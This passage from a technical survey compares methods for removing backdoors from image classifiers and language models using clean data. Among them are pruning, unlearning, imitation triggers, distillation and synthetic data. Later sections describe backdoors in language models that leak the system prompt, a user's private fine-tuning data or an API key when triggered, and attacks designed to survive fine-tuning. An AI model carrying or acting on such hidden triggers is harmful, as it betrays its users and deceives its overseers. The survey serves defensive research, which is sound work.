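L is the average loss on clean data, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's factor, and the maximum is over the allowed perturbations. The first term preserves accuracy on clean data. The second favours networks that stay accurate under perturbation, which lowers the masks of the sensitive neurons. The defender then removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold (0.2 in the main tests) and does no fine-tuning.

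The method uses clean data to measure both the network's accuracy and how each neuron responds to perturbation. A small set can be enough because the method masks neurons instead of tuning weights, and ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights. The perturbations are essential. When Wu and Wang dropped the loss term that includes them, no mask came close to zero, and pruning enough neurons to remove the backdoor damaged accuracy.

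The method's settings are harder to choose than its average results suggest. Wu and Wang varied the size of ε and the number of steps in the search for perturbations, using 500 images and the Blend attack, which mixes a faint image into the whole picture:

| ε | Search steps | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
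| 0.4 | 10 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

A user who chose by clean accuracy would pick the last row and keep almost a third of the backdoor's effect. With large perturbations and a thorough search, so many neurons look suspicious that the method can't identify the ones responsible for the backdoor. Wu and Wang recommend tuning against a known attack. They found that α = 0.2, which worked well against BadNets, also worked against Blend.

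### Changing what the network learns from clean data

A defender can also enlarge the gradients by first training the network on wrong labels. SEAM, the method from *Selective Amnesia*, gives each clean image a random incorrect label, draws new labels in every pass through the data, and trains until accuracy falls to about twice the level of guessing, or 20% for ten classes. It then trains on the correct labels until the network has relearned its task.

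If the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.99, the factor pₖ − yₖ for that class is −0.01 with the correct label and 0.99 with a wrong one, so the first step is about a hundred times larger with the wrong label. Zhu and colleagues expect most of the change to happen near the output and the earlier features to stay in place, so that the network relearns the ordinary task quickly. Clean images do not contain the trigger, so training on them in the second stage does not teach the backdoor again.

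A wrong label does not change aⱼ, though. If a channel is completely idle on clean images, its outgoing weights still have zero gradient, so the forgetting has to come from changes to parameters that both tasks use. Zhu and colleagues support the method with a linear approximation of the network around its current weights. Under this approximation, random labels cause the most forgetting of an unknown backdoor that a fixed clean set can produce. The approximation is most reliable for small changes in the weights, but SEAM is designed to make large ones.

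In tests of SEAM on CIFAR-10 and two other data sets, the forgetting stage needed clean images equal to only 0.1% of the training set, but relearning used 10%. The main measure of success was Fidelity, which compares accuracy with the attack success rate. With clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, SEAM reached a Fidelity of about 90% in under a minute. Fine-Pruning and two other methods took around an hour and reached between 50% and a little over 70%.

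Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, keep the correct labels and add a second goal. They fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on clean data and call this copy the teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same images with the loss

cross-entropy + β Σₗ ‖Aₗ(teacher) − Aₗ(student)‖.

Aₗ is an attention map, which shows where in the image the channels of layer l are most active. At each position, the method squares the channels' activations and adds them up, then scales the map to length 1. Squaring turns activations of 1 and 3 into 1 and 9, which gives the strongest responses more weight. The method uses clean images both as labelled examples and to produce the maps for the student to match.

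With 5% of the training data, this reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 37.4%. This is a little surprising because the teacher is itself a fine-tuned network and may have kept much of the backdoor. The fine-tuned networks may also have had accidental help from shifting the training images, which leaves black edges. Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest that this trained the networks to ignore patterns like the black-and-white patch used in BadNets. Li, Lyu and colleagues also used a different β for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack could not do.

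### Training against imitation triggers

None of these methods shows the network anything like a trigger. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, use the clean images to make one. Their method, I-BAU, looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

The inner step finds a single pattern δ that causes the most error when added to every clean image, and the outer step trains the network to give the correct labels anyway. The pattern resembles a trigger because it is the same for all images, whereas ordinary adversarial training, which defends against small malicious changes to inputs, finds a separate pattern for each image. The inner step increases the loss on the correct label, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class, and there can be more than one target.

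The obvious procedure is to alternate between the two steps. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times and found that the ASR fell slowly and erratically, with large differences between runs. When the weights change, the worst pattern changes too, and the simple procedure ignores this. I-BAU adds a correction to the gradient:

total gradient = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ,

where H is the average loss and dδ/dθ describes how the pattern responds to the weights. A standard theorem gives a formula for this response at points where ∂H/∂δ = 0, but there the correction itself is zero. I-BAU uses the formula as an approximation when the inner search has stopped short of such a point. Zeng and colleagues argue that the approximation need not be exact, because optimisation methods that use similar second-order information also tolerate errors in it.

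In the original tests, I-BAU still worked with 100 clean images, when none of the methods compared with it gave acceptable results. It assumes that the trigger is a pattern of limited size added to the input. Setting a generous limit had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy in those tests, so the defender doesn't need a precise value. The WaNet attack doesn't fit the assumption because its trigger bends each picture slightly instead of adding a single pattern, but I-BAU has worked against it in some later tests.

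In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) also make triggered copies of clean images. They label these copies correctly, compute the gradient of the loss for each filter, and prune the filters with the largest gradients. They tested the method with as few as two clean images per class, one for pruning and one for validation. Besides these images, the method needs the attacker's trigger, which they assume some other method has already recovered faithfully.

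### Reconstructing a trigger's effect inside the network

A defender may not need to know what the trigger looks like if they can work out what it does to the activations. The trigger-activated change (TAC) of a neuron is its average activation on triggered inputs minus its average on the same inputs without the trigger. Pruning neurons with a high TAC removes backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Measuring TAC directly requires the trigger, but Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) estimate it from clean data in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*.

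They work with the latent representation x̂, the activations just before the final layer. For each class k, they find the shortest vector sₖ that would move every clean image into that class:

minimise ½‖sₖ‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(x̂ᵢ + sₖ) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i.

Here wₖ is the vector of final-layer weights for class k. For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move into class k matters, so the 22,500 conditions for 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reduce to nine. Suppose there are only two classes, wₖ − wⱼ = (2, 0), and the hardest image scores 6 points lower for class k than for class j. The shortest s that meets the condition is (3, 0), which has length 3. If an attacker's training had reduced the gap to 2 points, the length would be 1.

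An unusually short vector therefore suggests the target class. To test for one, Iwahana and colleagues subtract the mean length over all classes from each vector's length, divide by the standard deviation, and flag a class if the result is below a threshold. Neural Cleanse, an older method, applies a similar test to patterns in the input. Iwahana and colleagues identified the target in all six attacks on each of three data sets, but they used a threshold of −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs) and −3.5 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The lowest value for a clean TinyImageNet network was −2.45, so a threshold of −2.0 would have raised a false alarm. The test also assumes that the attack has only one target class.

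The repair fine-tunes the network on two copies of each clean image's representation, one unchanged and one shifted by the target class's vector sₚ. Both keep the correct label:

loss = average of [ℓ(x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + β ℓ(x̂ᵢ + sₚ, yᵢ)],

where ℓ is the cross-entropy after the final layer. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, this reduced the average ASR on GTSRB from 98.95% to 2.39% and the accuracy from 94.23% to 93.94%. On TinyImageNet the ASR fell from 99.82% to 0.41%, at a cost of about three points of accuracy. A fine-tuning method called FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 2.02% against 2.43% and an accuracy of 92.86% against 92.24%.

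Iwahana and colleagues also tried the repair without identifying the target class, using the vector of a randomly chosen class at each step. The average ASR was still only 4.73% on CIFAR-10 and 3.94% on TinyImageNet, but accuracy on TinyImageNet was 53.81%, down from 58.88% with the target's vector. In these tests, knowing the target class mainly helped preserve accuracy.

Fine-tuning after pruning had mixed results in another of their experiments, where they pruned neurons according to the same reconstructed vector and then fine-tuned on clean data. Against BadNets on GTSRB, pruning cut the ASR to 0.30%, but fine-tuning raised it back to 98.81%. On TinyImageNet, the same fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 16.84% to 0.17%. Evidently, fine-tuning on clean examples can restore a backdoor that pruning has only disabled, even though the examples contain no trigger.

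### Keeping clean inputs away from the target class

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents LMR, a method that uses clean data to move ordinary images so far from the suspected target class that a trigger can't push them into it. LMR does this without imitating a trigger.

LMR first has to find the backdoor's target class. It trains a copy of the network to get a small batch of clean images wrong, until accuracy is close to chance. This suppresses the ordinary neurons more than the backdoor neurons, and LMR then picks the class with the highest average log-probability. According to the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, this found the right class in every test across five combinations of network and data set. However, it always picks a class, even when the network has no backdoor.

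Let z be the network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities (its logits), c the suspected class and y the correct one. The first phase of training combines three terms:

- cross-entropy on images from classes other than c;
- max(0, z_c − max z_j + 3) on the same images, with the maximum over j ≠ c, which penalises any image unless its best other class leads c by at least 3;
- max(0, max z_j − z_y + 0.5), with the maximum over j ≠ y, which keeps the correct class ahead of its rivals.

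The network may lose the ability to recognise class c during this phase. LMR then prunes the final-layer inputs whose weights into class c changed most and fine-tunes on clean images from all classes. It holds the pruned inputs at zero during fine-tuning to try to stop the backdoor from returning, as it did in some of the GTSRB tests.

The supplement explains why a margin on clean images can block an unseen trigger. If the trigger changes the final features by v, it can raise class c's score relative to its strongest rival b by at most ‖w_c − w_b‖·‖v‖. Suppose this limit is 3 for every image. If c trails b by 4 on a clean image, it will still trail by at least 1 after the trigger is added. The argument is sound, but a defender without the trigger can't measure v, and the value of 3 comes from experiments. Doubling all the final-layer weights would double the margin and the limit, so no fixed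 margin is safe for every network.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, which gives some idea of what each term does. They chose a low learning rate and little data so that plain fine-tuning would fail, and it left an ASR of 92.70%. Using the first two terms left an ASR of 69.57% with a margin of 1, 35.97% with a margin of 5 and 4.84% with a margin of 10. Adding the third term at a margin of 10 reduced it to 0.69%. Accuracy was between 96.2% and 96.5% throughout.

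LMR also works against some backdoors that stay inactive until the user compresses the model. In one such attack, the attack success rate was 0.40% on the full network and 99.99% after standard pruning for compression. Applying Fine-Pruning before compression reduced the rate in the compressed model to 83.01%, while applying LMR reduced it to 1.54%. Fine-Pruning targets channels that are inactive on ordinary images, but this attacker puts the backdoor in the part of the network that pruning is most likely to keep.

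In a test with a transformer, a different type of image network, LMR reduced the ASR of the Blend attack to 0.91% and kept clean accuracy at 94.00%. However, the supplement reports an accuracy of only 67.58% on the triggered images, so LMR did not fully remove the backdoor by the formal definition.

### Results from different studies

The following table gives average results for each method. The tests used different attacks and networks, so small differences between rows mean little. The results are for CIFAR-10, except in the first row and for one of the six attacks averaged in the Neural Attention Distillation row. The I-BAU figures come from tests by Yang and colleagues.

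| Method | Clean data | Use of clean data besides checking utility | ASR before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning (speech) | A held-out validation set | Finding idle channels; retraining | 77% → 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| ANP | 500 images | Finding neurons that cause errors when perturbed | 97.6% → 1.2% | 94.0% → 92.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 5% of the training set | Retraining; making attention maps | 99.0% → 7.2% | 83.5% → 80.8% |
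| I-BAU | 1% | Making an imitation trigger; retraining | 96.8% → 15.9% | 95.6% → 90.2% |
| SEAM | 0.1% to forget, 10% to relearn | Inputs for random labels; retraining | Reported as Fidelity | Reported as Fidelity |
| TAC reconstruction | 5% of the training set | Imitating the trigger's effect on activations; retraining | 99.7% → 2.4% | 93.7% → 92.2% |
| LMR | 1% | Finding the target class; enforcing a margin; retraining | 96.8% → 0.5% | 95.6% → 95.0% |

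Yang and colleagues describe the defender's data in the LMR tests as about 1% of the training set in one place and 1% of the test set in another, so it is unclear whether the defender has 500 CIFAR-10 images or 100.

Most of these figures come from the people who designed the method, and other researchers often get different results. Four of the studies tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 against attacks with the same names:

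| Study | Network | Clean data | ASR left, BadNets | ASR left, Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | 5% | 99.73% | 93.62% |
| Wu and Wang | ResNet-18 | 1% | 5.34% | 65.39% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5% | 100.00% | 13.96% |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1% | 4.04% | 9.39% |

The amount of clean data doesn't explain the pattern, since the two worst BadNets results came from the experiments with the most clean data. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that their network has so few neurons in its last convolutional layer that ordinary and backdoor functions share them. Iwahana and colleagues set the pruning ratio at 20%, but in the original experiments the ASR did not fall sharply until the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer. If their network was similar, they may have removed only neurons that neither clean nor triggered images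 activate. Iwahana and colleagues also used a different BadNets trigger, a picture of a sunflower, while Yang and colleagues used a 3×3-pixel patch.

ANP has a similar problem. Its designers reduced the ASR of Blend to 0.46% with 500 images and described the method as stable for ε between 0.2 and 0.7. Iwahana and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and five times as many images, but Blend kept an ASR of 91.12%. A user could not have detected the worst of these failures by measuring accuracy on clean data. When Fine-Pruning left the BadNets backdoor fully intact in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, the network's accuracy only fell from 93.81% to 93.68%.

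## How much clean data is needed, and what can replace it

To count as clean data, a defender's examples must be numerous enough, correctly labelled, free of triggers, drawn from the same distribution as the original training data, and include at least a few from every class or task. A set of 500 labelled photographs of traffic signs may still fall short if it shows British signs when the model was trained on German ones, includes no warning signs, or comes from a website where the attacker also posts pictures.

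### How few examples are enough

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, present a method called ULRL, for "unlearn and relearn". Like SEAM, it begins by making the network worse, but it uses the damage to locate the backdoor:

1. Train the network to increase its loss on the clean images, until its accuracy on them falls below 20%.
2. Measure how far the weights of each output neuron moved (there is one neuron per class), and flag the neurons that moved unusually far.
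3. Restore the original weights, then give the flagged neurons new random ones.
4. Fine-tune the whole network on the clean images with the loss

cross-entropy + α Σᵢ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ′),

where the sum runs over the flagged neurons, wᵢ is a neuron's current weight vector and wᵢ′ its original one. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the second term pushes each flagged neuron away from the direction that the attacker's training gave it.

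In one example, a Blend backdoor on CIFAR-10 targeted class 0. The first two steps flagged the neurons for classes 0 and 6, and ULRL replaced their 1,026 weights and biases. By the eighth pass of fine-tuning, the ASR had fallen from 99.92% to 0.49% and accuracy from 93.47% to 90.43%.

With 500 clean images, ULRL reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.18% to 1.23%, and average accuracy rose by 0.66 points. The rise is a little misleading, because three of the backdoored networks started with an accuracy of only 83% to 85% and had a lot of room to improve, while the other nine lost about a point on average. ULRL did less well on VGG19-BN, a different image network, where the average ASR after repair was 12.66% and one attack still succeeded 36.93% of the time. Min and colleagues report that a higher learning rate removes some of the remaining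 backdoors, but a defender needs the trigger to notice them.

They then varied the number of images from 50 to 5,000. With 50 or 100, the attack success rate stayed too high for the more complex attacks, including WaNet. They suspect that this is too few images to identify the right neurons. The attack success rate fell substantially at 250 images, and the best results came with 500 to 1,000. With 2,500 or more, the results fluctuated, perhaps because the settings suited the default of 500.

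I-BAU, which trains against an imitation trigger, also fails when clean data are very scarce. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a GTSRB traffic-sign network. The attack success rate (ASR) was 1% with 20 clean images per class and 100% with one, although accuracy with one image was still 93%. On CIFAR-10, against a different attack, one image per class left an ASR of 18% and cut accuracy to 52%.

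Papers usually give the amount of clean data as a share of the training set, which makes their requirements hard to compare. One per cent is 50 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only five on TinyImageNet. The requirement can also vary widely for a single method. Zhu and colleagues used 10% of the training data for SEAM's relearning stage on CIFAR-10, but found that 0.1% was enough for the backdoored models in the TrojAI competition.

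### Clean images without labels

A defender who has images but no labels can use the suspect model's outputs instead. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does this by distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher, here the suspect model). Since the images contain no trigger, the teacher's outputs should reflect its ordinary behaviour and not the backdoor.

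The student learns from probabilities, which carry more information than a single label. If zₖ is the teacher's score for class k, the probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A higher temperature T spreads the probability more evenly. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, which is zero when the two are equal.

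Pang and colleagues start the student as a copy of the teacher with some weights replaced by random ones, because an exact copy would have zero loss from the start and would keep the backdoor. The share of random weights rises from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last blocks. It is smallest in the early layers because they detect simple features that the student would struggle to relearn. When the early layers had the largest share instead, accuracy was 86.30% rather than 91.59%.

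With 2,500 unlabelled images, the method reduced the average attack success rate over six attacks from 97.18% to 3.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.48% to 0.54% on GTSRB. Plain fine-tuning with 2,500 labelled images left the rate at 21.31% on CIFAR-10 and 54.87% on GTSRB. Labels did help accuracy on GTSRB, where fine-tuning raised it from 97.91% to 99.81%, while the student's was 97.05%. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs also learns the teacher's ordinary mistakes, which correct labels would fix. The defender still needs a few labelled images to check how well the student performs.

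### Images from another source

Unlabelled images don't have to show anything the network can recognise. Pang and colleagues repaired their CIFAR-10 networks, which classify animals and vehicles, using images from other collections:

| Unlabelled images | Average ASR | Average accuracy | Highest ASR for one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 3.74% | 91.59% | 9.86% (WaNet) |
| 2,500 German traffic signs | 17.99% | 82.59% | 83.89% (WaNet) |
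| 2,500 from TinyImageNet | 15.32% | 91.06% | 61.75% (Blend) |
| 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes | 9.71% | 91.99% | 22.60% (WaNet) |

The averages are surprisingly good, but some individual results are near-total failures. Pang and colleagues suspect that the simple circles and triangles of traffic signs partly activate WaNet's backdoor, which the student then copies from the teacher. Adding more TinyImageNet images also raised the success rate of three attacks with faint triggers, possibly because some pictures from the web contain similar noise. Untampered images can activate a backdoor, as with the tennis ball that works like a trigger.

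*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences against seven attacks, varying only the source of the clean set, which was always 5% of the size of the training data. Clean images from the network's own training set gave the highest accuracy after repair, but fine-tuning on them sometimes left the backdoor in place, as with the Blend attack. Fine-tuning on new images could remove more of the backdoor, probably because the network fits them less closely and they produce larger updates.

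Those larger updates also reduce ordinary accuracy, which fell noticeably with synthetic images, ImageNet images, and even images that differed only in brightness. ANP and another method that changes few weights lost less accuracy than the fine-tuning methods. Wei and colleagues propose learning a transformation, guided by the suspect model, that makes the available images more like the original training data. They report that this substantially improves several defences.

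If the clean set is missing a class, fine-tuning gradually makes the network stop predicting that class. For example, if the set has no images of warning signs, yₖ in the fine-tuning gradient (pₖ − yₖ) · aⱼ is always 0 for "warning". With ReLU channels, aⱼ is never negative, so every step either lowers the weights into "warning" or leaves them unchanged. *PBP* (2024), a defence for malware classifiers, avoids this by assuming that the defender has examples of both harmful and harmless programs.

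More varied images can help even if they belong to none of the network's classes. When Pang and colleagues drew the same total of 2,000 images from more ImageNet classes, the attack success rate tended to fall while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Poisoned examples in the clean set

A few poisoned examples in a defence's clean set can do more harm than thousands of irrelevant ones. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added poisoned examples to the clean sets of several defences. On a GTSRB network with a BadNets backdoor, I-BAU left an attack success rate of 12.58% when all 1,000 images were clean and 81.82% when eight of them were poisoned. With Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it, the rate rose from 18.83% to 62.67% with 30 poisoned images.

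Training on a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" teaches the network the attacker's rule again. Both defences counter this by adding their imitation trigger to correctly labelled images, but I-BAU adds it to fewer of them. Zeng, Pan and colleagues think this is why I-BAU is more fragile.

Inspecting images by hand does not reliably remove the poisoned ones. Zeng, Pan and colleagues gave 48 people from three data-labelling companies 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, of which 100 were poisoned. When the attacker had changed both the image and its label, the inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average and rejected 9.13% of the clean ones. A defender who kept every image the inspectors approved would have about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones, or 1.3% poison, more than it took to defeat I-BAU on GTSRB. When the attacker had left the labels correct, the inspectors missed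 over 86% of the poisoned images and did little better than chance.

Meta-Sift looks for a clean subset automatically. It assumes that a model trained only on clean examples will do badly on poisoned ones, and so it searches for the split of the data that makes this difference as large as possible:

choose B to maximise Σ L(θ(B), z) over the examples z outside B,

where θ(B) are the weights of a model trained on B. Trying every split is impossible. Meta-Sift instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, which a small second network computes from the example's loss, and it trains the two networks together for a single pass. It repeats this several times, scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and keeps the images with the highest average weight in each class.

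In tests with twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, whereas five older methods often did worse than random selection. With a set chosen by Meta-Sift, I-BAU left an attack success rate of 10.65% on GTSRB. Zeng, Pan and colleagues also disguised the poisoned images with noise designed to fool Meta-Sift, but the 1,000 images it selected still included none of them.

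Meta-Sift needs poisoned examples to be a minority in every class. Its precision also falls as the requested set grows. Against one attack that leaves labels unchanged, it stayed precise only up to about 2,000 of the 39,209 GTSRB images, which is enough for most repairs but not for training a new model. *FLARE* (2024) lists other clues that screening methods use, including how early in training the network learns an example and whether the network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly.

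Adding more clean examples to a slightly contaminated set may not dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models and an image classifier on poisoned sets too small to plant a backdoor. The same poisoned examples planted a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can't tell that the trigger matters. Clean examples without the trigger let it link the behaviour to the trigger. The experiments did not test repairs, but the result may also apply to them, because a defender's clean set usually has the same task and format as the model's ordinary inputs.

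### Pruning from the weights alone

A defender with no trustworthy images can still examine the weights. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the fact that a small trigger produces a large change in the output. They therefore expect backdoor channels to be unusually sensitive. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For channel k in layer l, this constant is at most

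‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁),

where wₖ holds the channel's own weights and σ(W) is the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. The factors from earlier layers are the same for every channel in layer l, so the method, CLP, only compares the channels' own weights. It prunes any channel whose value exceeds the layer's mean by more than u standard deviations.

Suppose a layer has 19 channels with a value of 1 and one with a value of 5. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. With u = 3, the threshold is about 3.8 and CLP prunes the channel with a value of 5, but with u = 5, the threshold is about 5.6 and it prunes nothing.

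CLP takes under three seconds on an ordinary processor. In the original tests, it reduced the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% on CIFAR-10 (with u = 3) and from 97.47% to 1.89% on TinyImageNet (with u = 5), while accuracy fell by about one point or less. Zheng and colleagues recommend a u between 3 and 4 for most networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. Someone with no data could not even use accuracy to choose a value.

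The assumption that backdoor channels are unusually sensitive fails if the trigger is large. A trigger can change a channel's activation by at most the channel's Lipschitz constant times the trigger's size. If the backdoor needs to change the activation by 6, a trigger of size 1 requires a constant of at least 6, but a trigger of size 12 requires only 0.5, which an ordinary channel may have. Chen, Zeng and colleagues give this as the reason for CLP's failures on GTSRB, where it left WaNet with an ASR of 99% and Blend with 85%. But CLP also reduced the WaNet network's accuracy to 1%, so its threshold was probably wrong for that network too. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues had used CLP to reduce WaNet's ASR to 0.56%.

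### Making synthetic images from the model

Another option is to reconstruct images from the suspect model and give them to a defence that normally needs real ones. Privacy researchers call this model inversion, and the simplest version searches for pixels that the model confidently assigns to a chosen class. The result usually looks like noise. Later versions search only among the images that a generator can produce. The generator is a network trained to turn a vector z into a realistic picture G(z), alongside a discriminator D that scores how realistic the picture is. The search minimises

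L(f(G(z)), y) − D(G(z)),

where f is the suspect model and y is the chosen class.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues generated synthetic images of traffic signs with almost perfect visual quality, but the average attack success rate after I-BAU was more than ten times higher with these images than with real photographs. They found two causes. First, a tiny pattern could change the model's answers on the synthetic images, and I-BAU removed this pattern instead of the trigger. Second, the model did not fit the synthetic images as closely as its own training data, so fine-tuning on them changed the weights too much and reduced accuracy.

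Their method, FRED, adds a term for each problem:

- −cos(f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ)), which favours images whose class scores stay similar when the most disruptive small pattern δ is added;
- ‖∇L(f(G(z)), y)‖₁, the total size of the loss gradients with respect to the model's weights, which favours images that the model already fits.

In a test of the separate terms, raising the weight on the first term from 10 to 1,000 cut the ASR from 27% to 2%. The second term mainly protected accuracy.

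The following averages cover eight attacks on GTSRB. All rows except the last use I-BAU for repair. Before repair, the networks averaged 97.1% accuracy and 99.8% ASR.

| What the defender uses | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real images per class | 96.6% | 4.5% |
| Real images from another traffic-sign collection | 63.2% | 32.0% |
| Synthetic images made pixel by pixel | 62.8% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic images from a generator | 88.1% | 21.9% |
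| Synthetic images from FRED | 93.0% | 7.1% |
| The weights alone (CLP) | 67.8% | 29.3% |

FRED needs data because someone has to train its generator on related images. For GTSRB, these images came from the same collection as those in the second row. Using them directly gave poor results, partly because some of the network's classes may have had few or no matching images. So instead of images from the right distribution, FRED needs a generator that can produce similar ones. A defender whose model analyses medical scans may be unable to find either suitable images or such a generator.

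Chen, Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the triggers, and it found none in FRED's synthetic images, even though the suspect model guides the search and might have introduced them. When half of the generator's training images contained a trigger, the classifier found it in only 2% of the output. They also prove that a generator trained on clean images will not produce triggered ones if it reaches an ideal equilibrium with the discriminator. Actual training may not reach that equilibrium, so the experiments are better evidence.

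Synthetic images can also supplement a very small real set. Using one real image per class plus 20 from FRED lowered the ASR from 100% to 0% on the GTSRB network that had kept its backdoor, and raised accuracy from 93% to 98%.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a new task

People who adapt a pretrained model often have plenty of clean data, but for a different task from the one the model was first trained on. Some train a small classifier on top of an encoder, which turns an input into a list of features. If they freeze the encoder's weights, a trigger still produces whatever features the attacker chose.

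The new classifier determines how those features affect the answer. If only the trigger activates a feature, training on clean data doesn't change its outgoing weights, so its effect on the answer is more or less random. An attacker who wants a particular answer can instead make triggered inputs produce the same features as ordinary inputs from the corresponding class. The classifier then learns to link those features to that answer from the user's own clean data.

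If the user fine-tunes the whole model, the outcome depends on how the new task's gradients relate to the backdoor's. Let L_b be the model's error in giving the target output on triggered inputs, and L_t its error on the new task. One small step with learning rate η changes the first by about

−η ∇L_b · ∇L_t.

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative, L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the backdoor doesn't change. If they point in similar directions, ordinary training makes the backdoor stronger. A user can calculate ∇L_t but not ∇L_b, because calculating ∇L_b requires the trigger and the target output.

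An attacker can design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack from the same year that aligns the gradients of poisoned examples with those of clean tasks, so that the backdoor lasts through several rounds of fine-tuning. The paper's own experiments use backdoors in language-model agents that were not prepared this way. Fine-tuning on a new task erased some of them, weakened others and left others intact. The paper calls a fourth outcome rerouting. Kurita and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that backdoors in pretrained language models could outlast fine-tuning.

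These outcomes are hard to interpret without knowing how much a backdoor fades under any further training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), which plants eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, measures this with a control model that continues training on ordinary web text with no triggers.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning on an unrelated task did not fully remove the backdoor. The length of the input triggers this backdoor, which makes the model output its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator. The backdoor was planted with programming exercises, and the model was then fine-tuned to classify news articles. It still leaked the prompt in about 40% of triggered cases. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

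In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker releases a model that, after a user fine-tunes it on private data, reveals that data in response to a special instruction. The extracted text matched the private data more closely as fine-tuning increased from one pass through the data to ten. The backdoor may not have become stronger, since a model also memorises more of its data with each pass, but it clearly remained. The paper attributes this to the special instruction being so unlike the user's own examples that training on them has little effect on the response to it. The result from *MetaBackdoor* is consistent with this explanation, although neither experiment compares a similar task with a distant one.

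## Knowing the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to any prompt, watch how the model responds, and then train or edit the model to behave differently. With only clean data, the defender must weaken that response without ever seeing it.

### What counts as knowing it

In most of the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the trigger is either the word "BadMagic" at a random position in the prompt or the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start. A defender may know only part of this. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.)

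| What the defender knows | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The exact string and its position | "Current year: 2024" at the start | Making triggered prompts at will |
| The string but not its position | "BadMagic", somewhere in the prompt | Trying several positions |
| The form or length | A fixed phrase of about five tokens | Narrowing a search |
| An approximation | "year: 2024" | Making prompts that may activate the backdoor |

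The trigger's exact position and wording may matter little. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving the trigger around the prompt had minimal effect on the response, and that other trigger words also produced harmful responses. However, *Lethe* (2025) describes a stricter attack that places several trigger tokens in different parts of the prompt and works only if all of them are present.

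A trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a string, in which case the defender has to rewrite each prompt instead of adding something to it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions attacks that spread the trigger across a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model.

Even knowing the exact trigger string may not be enough. In one attack that Kim and colleagues built, the model writes a secret API key into its answer only if the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. A defender who tried the trigger on a question about cooking would see a normal answer.

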